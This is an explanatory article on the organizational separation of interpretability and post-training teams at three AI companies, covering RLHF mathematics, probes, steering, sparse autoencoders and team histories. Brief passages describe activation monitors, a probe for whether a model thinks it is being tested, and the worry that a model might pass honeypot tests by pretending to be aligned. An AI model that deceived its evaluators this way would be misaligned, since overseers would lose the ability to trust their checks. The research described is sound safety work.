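# Organizational separation of interpretability and post-training teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

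## Interpretability teams, post-training teams and what separates them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini families of large language models, programs that write text using patterns learned from a very large amount of it. Each company has interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field's "mechanistic" branch try to reverse-engineer those computations. Other employees do post-training, which is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text and that gives it the behaviour and skills of a released product. The two groups have mostly worked in different teams.

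Anthropic describes its Interpretability team's work as "a foundation for AI safety" on the team's web page. But a finding about a model's internals protects people only when someone uses it in production, meaning the training, checking and monitoring of the models that users receive. Some interpretability methods have reached production, while others have stayed in research papers. The separation between interpretability and post-training teams may be one reason, but assessing this requires some knowledge of what each team does.

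### How a company makes a released model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm feeds the model text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference post-training makes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, executive orders and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

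*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic post-training recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

The developers then built a reward model, which turns human preferences into a number. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. People are inconsistent when they give marks, which is why, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers ask them to compare answers instead. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score. Its training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the pairs that the rankings contain:

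$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

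Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. On average the logarithm measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, a distance with the name Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement: without it, the algorithm can find odd text that scores well and that no person would like.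 A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had cost the model some of its performance on standard language tests. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Training pipelines have grown since then. Lambert describes many rounds of training for models such as ChatGPT and Claude by 2026, and a newer stage that rewards a model when its answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, is checked and found correct. He estimates that the technical teams that train language models have tens to hundreds of people. Anyone who changes the objective above is therefore changing something that many colleagues depend on.

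Post-training also serves two purposes. Alignment fine-tuning is meant to make a model honest, harmless and true to its intended character, while product post-training is meant to make it useful and pleasant, for instance at coding or conversation. Anthropic's job advertisements show how one company divides this work. The *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* role involves training models for moal reasoning, honesty and good character, and "collaborat[ing] across teams" to get the improvements into production models. The *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* role involves taking base models through the complete sequence of training and delivering the version of Claude that people use, with incident duty on some weekends. The production team's remit also includes alignment and safety, and both advertisements mention RLHF and constitutional AI, a method in which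 a model gives feedback based on written principles. The two teams therefore differ more in purpose than in technique. Even the alignment fine-tuning team must hand over its work before it reaches users, though the team that receives it uses the same kind of training methods.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Interpretability methods are white-box, meaning that they use the activations or the model's weights. Behavioural methods use only what the model writes or does, including its written reasoning.

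Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer, but three are enough to show the basic tools. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains probes with a toy model of that size. Suppose a user's message about a weapon produces the activations $h = (0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$; all the numbers in this example are invented.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two sets. The probe multiplies each activation in $h$ by its weight, adds the results and then adds the offset, which gives the score $w \cdot h + b$. With $w = (1,\ -1,\ 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, a message with activations $h = (0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$ scores $0.8 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.3$. If the threshold is zero, the probe flags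 it. Probing does not change the model. A probe's quality depends on its labelled examples, and the correlation it finds may not be what drives the model's behaviour.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. With $v = (1,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ and $\alpha = -0.4$, the activations become $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$. The same probe now outputs $-0.2$ and raises no flag. The researcher can find out whether the model's answer also changes by having the model generate it.

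A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time is misleading. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing $h$ accurately and penalizes it for using many features at once. Suppose the dictionary holds five feature directions, more than there are activations, including $d_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ and $d_2 = (0,\ 1,\ 0)$. The SAE can then write $h$ as $0.8\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$, with the other three features at zero. After looking through many texts, a researcher might find that $d_1$ is active wherever weapons come up and $d_2$ wherever the text is a question. In these terms, the steering step above halved the weapons feature, from 0.8 to 0.4, and left the question feature unchanged.

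According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers who train a probe start with a concept and look for it in the network, whereas those who train an SAE first break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. An SAE can therefore reveal things that nobody thought to look for, but it takes much more work and the meaning of its features is open to dispute.

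### What separation means

Two teams at the same company can be separate in four ways. The first is the reporting line, which includes the managers above each team and how far up their chains of management meet. The second is staff, meaning whether the same people do both kinds of work, move between the teams or write papers together. Jeff Wu, for example, was a primary author of the InstructGPT paper and later a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third is tools and code. Interpretability researchers may be able to run their methods inside the training software while a model trains, or they may have only a finished copy of the model and software of their own. The fourth is the release process, specifically when a team's work comes in and whether its findings can change or delay a release.

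Teams can be separate in some respects, such as reporting lines, staff, tools or the release process, and not in others. Two teams may report to the same director without ever looking at each other's code, or share nearly all their code while reporting to different directors. Outsiders can learn about reporting lines from memos and press reports, about staff from author lists, and about tools from job advertisements and technical papers. The best source on the release process is usually the system card, the developer's published report on the tests and safeguards of a particular model.

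Any one of these sources can mislead. In late November 2026, Anthropic's research pages listed Interpretability beside Alignment, Economics, Engineering, Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Science. Post-training had no entry, which may mean only that it publishes little, and the listing did not show who any of the teams reported to. The company's job advertisements describe its research staff as "a single cohesive team", which is recruiting language but still a reason not to read too much into team names.

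### Four routes into production

Sharkey and colleagues list the practical aims of interpretability, including monitoring models for dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, predicting their behaviour and improving their training. In January 2025 they judged that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" towards most of its goals. For a company releasing a model, these aims correspond to four ways a method can enter production.

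1. It can act on training directly. A probe's score might become part of the reward, so that the algorithm maximizes $r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda s(h)$, where $s(h)$ is the score for an unwanted property and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Or the developers might steer the model during training.
2. It can guide the choice of training data. Researchers use activations to find examples likely to push the model towards an unwanted trait, and the post-training team removes or rewrites them. The training algorithm stays as it was.
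3. It can serve in the release audit, the examination of a model's alignment before release. Astral Codex Ten describes a case from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic used a linear probe to estimate how often the model represented its situation as a test.
4. It can run as a deployed monitor, a classifier that reads activations while users talk to the released model and flags or blocks misuse.

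The routes differ in how much the post-training team has to do. For an audit, the team supplies a copy of the model and reads a report. A monitor requires even less from the team, since the people who run the company's misuse filters can install it. To change the reward, the team has to alter the training run.

### What to expect if structure matters

The programmer Melvin Conway argued in *How do committees invent?* (1968) that organizations produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures" of their organizations. He offered the article to the *Harvard Business Review* in 1967, which rejected it because, he recalls, he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it the following April. Two components work together only if their designers have agreed on how they connect, and to agree they have to talk. Some designs are therefore out of reach for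 a given organization "because the necessary communication paths do not exist" (quoted in a 2022 summary of the article). A manager can't simply open every path, because people need time to work and the number of possible pairs grows with about half the square of the headcount, reaching 4,950 in a group of 100.

Management researchers made the idea testable as the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that ties between people (communication, a shared location, a common employer) will match the technical dependencies between their tasks. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of it. Among the 50 that described firms and industries, 70% found clear mirroring, 22% found partial mirroring and 8% found none. Sixteen of these looked inside single firms, the closest parallel to teams at an AI company, and twelve of the sixteen found that communication followed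 technical dependency. Colfer and Baldwin stress that the cause can run either way. Managers may group people around an existing technical design, or people may design only what their grouping allows.

The exceptions include 20 studies in which firms deliberately knew more than their own tasks required, which Colfer and Baldwin call partial mirroring. All of these firms did well, but researchers tend to study successful firms, so the figure probably overstates the strategy's benefits. In five cases, a well-mirrored organization was so closely arranged around its current design that it missed a new one that cut across its divisions. In ten studies, firms split up work before they understood how the parts depended on one another. Chrysler, for instance, gave a supplier a written specification for windscreen wipers; the supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the second attempt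 relied on daily telephone calls. The largest exception is open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software, where 10 of 18 studies found no mirroring, apparently because contributors who can all see and change the same code need fewer direct ties. Burton and Galvin, in *Modularity, value and exceptions to the mirroring hypothesis*, call the overall support mixed. Colfer and Baldwin's sample stops in 2015, before any company had an RLHF pipeline for a chatbot, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

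Applied to interpretability, the hypothesis predicts that methods one team can hand to another as a report or a small classifier will reach production before methods that need joint work on the training code. A probe on a layer with 10,000 activations is a list of 10,001 numbers, and whoever installs it needs to know little more than the layer and the threshold. The interpretability team has to refit the probe for each new model, but it can do that alone. A penalty inside the reward interacts with the scale of the reward model's scores and with $\beta$, and it takes up memory and time on every step. A change on either side may force a change on the other, which is almost word for word Colfer and Baldwin's definition of a technical dependency. Guidance on training data falls between the two, since a list of bad examples is easy to pass on, but someone has to trust it enough to delete them.

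It also follows that a company whose interpretability and post-training staff overlap or share code should act on training directly sooner than others. If structure is the cause, teams should merge before a method is put to new use. If managers merge teams because a method has begun to work, the order should be reversed. The open-source exception also suggests that access to shared code may matter more than who reports to whom.

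### Rival explanations

Three other factors could produce much the same pattern. First, post-training staff may have left a method alone because it did not beat something simpler, as researchers found for SAEs on several practical tasks. Second, the method may need too much computation. For one token, the probe above takes 10,000 multiplications, while the encoding half of an SAE with a million features takes ten billion. Lambert puts individual experiments on scaling reinforcement learning at 10,000 to 100,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do the computing), so a method that adds a tenth to the running time uses another 1,000 to 10,000 hours per experiment. Third, the labs may deliberately keep the people who check a model independent of those who train it, on the argument that a probe loses its value as a test once a model has been trained against it.

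Three of the four explanations predict that audits come early, because a report is easier to hand over than a change to the reward, takes less computing and engineering, and leaves the checker independent. The order in which the routes open therefore cannot settle which explanation is right, but their other predictions differ. If a method's results are weak, it should do badly on every route, including those that need no cooperation, and behavioural methods should replace it. If adoption depends on computing and engineering requirements, a probe that needs little of either should enter training about as readily as it enters a monitor. If the independence is deliberate, there should be a written policy against training on certain signals, and it should hold even where the teams share code. The evidence for organizational structure would be strongest where a method needs little computing and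 engineering, has worked in tests and meets no objection of principle, but still isn't adopted until a reorganization or a shared code base brings the two teams together.

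## 2017–2022: human feedback becomes the production method

Training on human feedback reached users well before interpretability did, though it began far from any product. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train programs on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind and two at OpenAI. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the program was trained to maximize the reward it predicted. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robots. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the contractors saw less than 1% of what the program did. The motive was partly safety, since a program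 that maximizes a badly chosen reward may do something its designers never wanted.

OpenAI's Reflection team, led by Paul Christiano, then applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Contractors preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, contractors still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

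### InstructGPT

The next project, InstructGPT, dealt with whatever requests OpenAI's customers typed. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, led it in OpenAI's Alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses. Most of the training prompts came from customers who were trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. All three models were trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

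Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks that required answers based only on a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors had learned the researchers' standards, which might have biased the result, but a second group who had produced no training data gave similar judgments.

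Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took 1.8% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3: 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations per second.) These figures leave out the contractors' wages, the reward model and the failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues say that even with data collection and experimental runs, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's. Alignment methods can also make a model worse at other tasks, a loss called an alignment tax, and they warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the tax for InstructGPT.

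OpenAI now had a cheap way to make a model that customers liked better, but InstructGPT was still far from safe. It usually obeyed harmful requests, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. It was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

### Anthropic's two training papers

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, worked on harmlessness directly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used models with up to 52 billion parameters and collected two sets of comparisons. In one set, contractors asked for help and picked the better answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse one. A reward model trained mostly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture of both worked. The team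 retrained the reward model and the assistant about once a week and gave each new version to the contractors, which improved both the data and the assistant.

Small models did worse on standard language tests after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. But models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. Companies therefore had little commercial reason to skip RLHF on models of the size they would want to sell.

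Contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, so the assistant still often refused to engage with them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's own, guided by around ten written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one about breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticizes its answer against a principle and rewrites it, several times over, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. The developers train the reward model on these comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then use reinforcement learning as before.

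Contractors preferred the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant to the ones trained on human harm labels, although their instructions to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers favoured it somewhat. Constitutional AI also shows how easily researchers could add a new idea to this kind of training. It changed the source of the preference data, while the reward model and the reinforcement learning software could stay largely the same.

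### From image circuits to small transformers

Meanwhile, Chris Olah's group at OpenAI was studying networks that recognize images. Its Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*, ran from March 2020 to April 2021. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. The researchers found neurons that respond to curves, dog heads or cars, and devoted two articles and seven lines of evidence to showing that a handful of neurons do detect curves. They also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and paws.

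Olah moved to Anthropic in 2021 and continued his research programme there, largely without his earlier group. Of the nine authors listed in the *Distill* thread's citation, only Olah also co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), Anthropic's first large interpretability paper. Shan Carter, another of the nine, had joined him by October 2023.

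The new subject was the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and Claude. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered transformers with only one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page that collects this work, lists several more papers from 2022. In March the team argued that models learn from their prompts mainly through "induction heads", attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. The evidence for large models was indirect. In September the team used toy models to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Superposition would explain why one neuron responded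 to both cats and cars.

Anthropic studied tiny models because nobody could yet say what most neurons in the MLP layers did. Lack of access to large models wasn't the reason, since by December 2021 the company had its own software, Garcon, for inspecting them.

### Who worked on both

Anthropic's December 2021 circuits paper lists 25 authors, all of whom are also among the 31 on its April 2022 RLHF paper. But the company was so small that an author list could include much of the technical staff, so the contribution statements better show who did what. The RLHF paper credits Yuntao Bai with running most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse with building the reinforcement learning software. The interpretability researchers had supporting roles in the RLHF work. Nelson Elhage worked on pretraining, Catherine Olsson advised on data collection, Neel Nanda joined discussions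 of research priorities, and Olah helped with discussions and evaluation software.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the clearest example of someone who worked on both human feedback and interpretability. He led the work on the reinforcement learning software, and two months after the RLHF paper came out he was co-managing an interpretability project and was one of three people who graded its neurons by hand. Others moved between the two areas later. Tom Henighan had helped pretrain the models for the RLHF paper, and by January 2024 he and four others had written the interpretability team's priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

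There was less overlap at OpenAI. Chelsea Voss, one of the nine *Distill* authors, also worked full-time on the summarization project for most of its duration. None of the nine is among InstructGPT's 20 authors, though Olah had left by then. Researchers also talked with people at other companies. Anthropic's interpretability team thanked Jeff Wu and Jacob Hilton, both InstructGPT authors, for conversations that had clarified its thinking in 2022.

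DeepMind also worked on both human feedback and interpretability. Its dialogue model Sparrow (2022) learned from human judgements, and Bai and colleagues likened their constitution to Sparrow's division of harm into separate areas. In 2021, Tom McGrath and others used probes to look for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. McGrath isn't among the Sparrow paper's 34 authors. Sparrow stayed a research model, so neither line of work had reached a product at DeepMind by the end of 2022.

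### Softmax Linear Units

In June 2022 Anthropic's interpretability researchers proposed changing the model itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, reasoned that preventing superposition during training would be easier than untangling it afterwards. They altered the activation function, the formula that each MLP layer applies to its neurons. The usual function, GeLU, treats every neuron separately. Theirs, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

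$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add to 1, and gives the largest numbers by far the largest shares. A feature on one neuron, $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, comes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, shrinks to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. This favors giving each feature its own neuron.

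By itself, the change made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. To fix this, the researchers added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. SoLU models then performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size, at scales up to 50 billion parameters, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure interpretability, the graders spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the largest and closest to a commercial model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The graders saw 60 neurons from each model, so this difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

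The added LayerNorm may also have undone part of SoLU's benefit. It enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread over many neurons can survive as small activations, which a grader looking only at strong responses would miss. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in their own models. In a later note, they called the grading test "probably not a good guide" to designing models whose neurons each have one meaning.

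No public source connects SoLU with a released model. Because Anthropic has not published Claude's architecture, this is weaker evidence against its use than it would be for an open model, but the researchers themselves expected resistance. If a change reduced performance, companies would have to spend millions of dollars more to get an equally good model, which the researchers thought "a tough sell". Adopting SoLU would also have meant pretraining a new model, a decision outside the post-training team's control. The interpretability team soon turned to a method that left the model unchanged. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer after it had been trained.

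### Did interpretability have anything to hand over?

The simplest explanation for the divergence is that feedback training improved a product immediately, while interpretability had nothing ready for a production team to use. Most of the evidence from 2022 supports this explanation. OpenAI could show that feedback training improved a 175-billion-parameter model's answers to customers' prompts. The best-understood transformers had two layers and lacked the part that Elhage and colleagues considered the main obstacle. They added that even if every neuron in a model like GPT-3 were easy to interpret, people would still need a way to combine millions of explanations into an overall picture.

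Organizational distance explains much less at this stage. Elhage trained the SoLU models himself on Anthropic's own training infrastructure, and the chief executive graded neurons. Interpretability researchers were very close to the people who decided what Anthropic built, yet there is no sign that SoLU was used in a released model.

Like interpretability, feedback training started on toy problems, and it took almost five years to get from Atari games to InstructGPT. Its advantage was that researchers could easily compare results at every step by measuring how often people preferred them. Interpretability had no such measure, and the SoLU researchers came to distrust the one they created.

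The people who trained models also had uses for interpretability. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, meaning that its answers should match its beliefs, but "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs," so they measured whether its answers were true. Bai and colleagues worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface".

One white-box tool came out of the RLHF project rather than the circuits research. Stanislav Fort, an author of the RLHF paper, tested a filter that compares the model's activations on a request with its activations on ordinary requests for help and rejects the outliers. The filter caught most strange or harmful requests with few or no harmful examples to learn from. Bai and colleagues did not report deploying it, but it resembled the activation monitors that companies later built.

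## 2023–2024: where the three companies placed the two kinds of team

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon far more people worked on training with human feedback than had been in the small research groups that developed it. Interpretability also grew over the next two years, but mostly in research teams focused mainly on future, more capable models. By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had interpretability researchers, but no public source shows that they worked in the teams that post-trained the released models.

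### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Capabilities research makes models better at all kinds of tasks. Alignment capabilities research develops methods, such as RLHF and constitutional AI, for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science examines how well those methods work and whether the results will carry over to more capable models. Anthropic put mechanistic interpretability under alignment science. It compared alignment capabilities to a "blue team" that develops new methods and alignment science to a "red team" that exposes their limits.

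Anthropic wanted interpretability researchers to check models because behavioural tests might not be enough. A future model might pass even "honeypot" tests, which tempt it to misbehave, either because it is aligned or because it is pretending to be. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches, "but merely very difficult with interpretability". It hoped researchers could eventually read a model the way programmers review code. If alignment turned out to be easy, the company expected its training methods to matter most. The harder alignment proved, the more the company expected to depend on alignment science to find flaws in those methods.

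This resembles deliberately keeping checkers independent of trainers, one of the rival explanations for why interpretability methods stayed out of training. But Anthropic set no rule against training on what interpretability found. It expected that reliably detecting bad behaviour would help it find better training methods, and it wanted to put safety research into real systems "as quickly as possible".

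The essay classified projects and did not describe teams. Interpretability had its own team, with 18 members in June 2024 according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). Anthropic was looking for at least five more senior engineers and two managers. The team worked most closely with the Alignment team, and Anthropic called the borders between its teams "porous in the best ways". Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic's alignment researchers in May 2024.

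Fine-tuning used different methods from interpretability. In *Claude's Character*, a June 2024 post, Anthropic said that Claude 3 was the first model to receive "character training" as part of its alignment fine-tuning. This was a variant of constitutional AI in which Claude ranked its own answers by how well they fitted a trait such as curiosity. Anthropic described no step that used the model's activations.

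Anthropic's job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability*, online in April 2024, described three interpretability subteams. The company preferred to pair a technical lead, who worked out the research agenda, with a manager who handled hiring, careers and relations with other teams. It believed that research, engineering, project management and people management were too much for one person in a larger team. A January 2026 advertisement, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, still paired managers with research leads. Neither advertisement identifies the executive above the managers, so outsiders can't tell where the interpretability and fine-tuning teams' reporting lines met.

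The 2024 advertisement describes interpretability work as touching "nearly all parts of our research org and infrastructure". Less is public about work with post-training staff. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, also online in January 2026, Anthropic listed Alignment Science and Societal Impacts among the teams that interpretability researchers often worked with. It also described a project on "Interpretability Architectures" with the Pretraining team but did not mention fine-tuning or post-training. The list only gives examples, so the omission is weak evidence of distance between the teams. Still, the Pretraining team would have to adopt an architectural change such as SoLU, so by 2026 interpretability researchers had an established way to work on the earliest stage of training.

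Anthropic also connected interpretability to release decisions through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment to reach safety milestones before developing or deploying models above certain capability levels. The Interpretability team planned its research with those milestones in mind. But its daily work was still "very exploratory", and the 2024 post describes no interpretability test that a model had to pass before release.

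### OpenAI

OpenAI separated the two kinds of work more sharply. In July 2023 Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, told Daniel Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the 2022 alignment team had two parts. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" worked on problems that OpenAI did not have yet. ChatGPT's success then created a lot of RLHF work, and Leike said that the alignment team was "never the place to do it". Practical alignment moved to many other teams, where probably more than a hundred people worked on it. Scalable alignment became the Superalignment team, with about 20 people.

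OpenAI placed interpretability in the smaller group. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy and let it take over most of the research. Interpretability was part of the checking, in which automated tools would search the system for "problematic internals". OpenAI described this work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT.

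The team's interpretability researchers wanted to automate their own work. In one project, they showed GPT-4 the text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and had it explain what the neuron responded to. They tested each explanation by having a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. This let them score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 without human graders. Leike told Filan that the explanations generally weren't very good, partly because most neurons don't do anything that people can easily describe.

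In March 2024 the team released Transformer Debugger, software for investigating particular behaviours of small language models. Before writing any code, a researcher could see which neurons, attention components or SAE features contributed to a model's choice of one token over another, and switch some of them off to find out whether the choice changed. The tool was built for understanding individual answers, so it had no role in training, which involves millions of answers.

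Leike argued that his team could tolerate a higher alignment tax than a product team could, because a chatbot has to compete for customers, while an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its own company. This freed the team to try methods whose tax would be too high for a product, but it also removed the pressure to lower the tax, and that pressure had helped RLHF spread. Leike did not want the team to be isolated. He said its methods should help align GPT-5, and that easier cooperation with other teams was part of the reason to work at OpenAI. He also thought Superalignment was poorly placed to audit the company's models, because a real audit should come from outsiders. By that standard, putting checkers and trainers on different teams at the same company gives the checkers only limited independence.

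Post-training had different leaders. When Barret Zoph resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, he wrote that he had helped build the post-training team from scratch with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and others. Schulman also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

Superalignment lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, August 2024). *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reports that OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. The Obsolete Newsletter later cited reporting by Fortune that the team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised. So the team's weak position may have had as much to do with resources as with its place in the organization.

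The reorganization briefly brought alignment and post-training closer together. OpenAI made Schulman the scientific lead of its alignment work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He had helped build the post-training team and now directed alignment research as well. But he left for Anthropic in August, Obsolete reported, before it was clear whether shared leadership would help interpretability reach production.

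Several safety experts told The Information that "roping off" Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic. The same article warned that the new structure appeared to give more power to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These opinions were about safety research in general, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular interpretability method would have reached users sooner under one management.

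The end of Superalignment split up its interpretability researchers, but interpretability research continued at OpenAI. Jeff Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked on the neuron explanations, were among the departures Fortune had listed by August 2024. Leo Gao and Dan Mossing stayed and were still publishing interpretability research at OpenAI in 2025.

### Google DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. This put DeepMind's interpretability researchers in the same organization as the people who trained Gemini, Google's main language model, though still in a different team.

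According to an August 2024 staff post, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability researchers worked in AGI Alignment, one of two parts of its AGI Safety & Alignment team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most intellectual work.) The other part, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. It had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary, and had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

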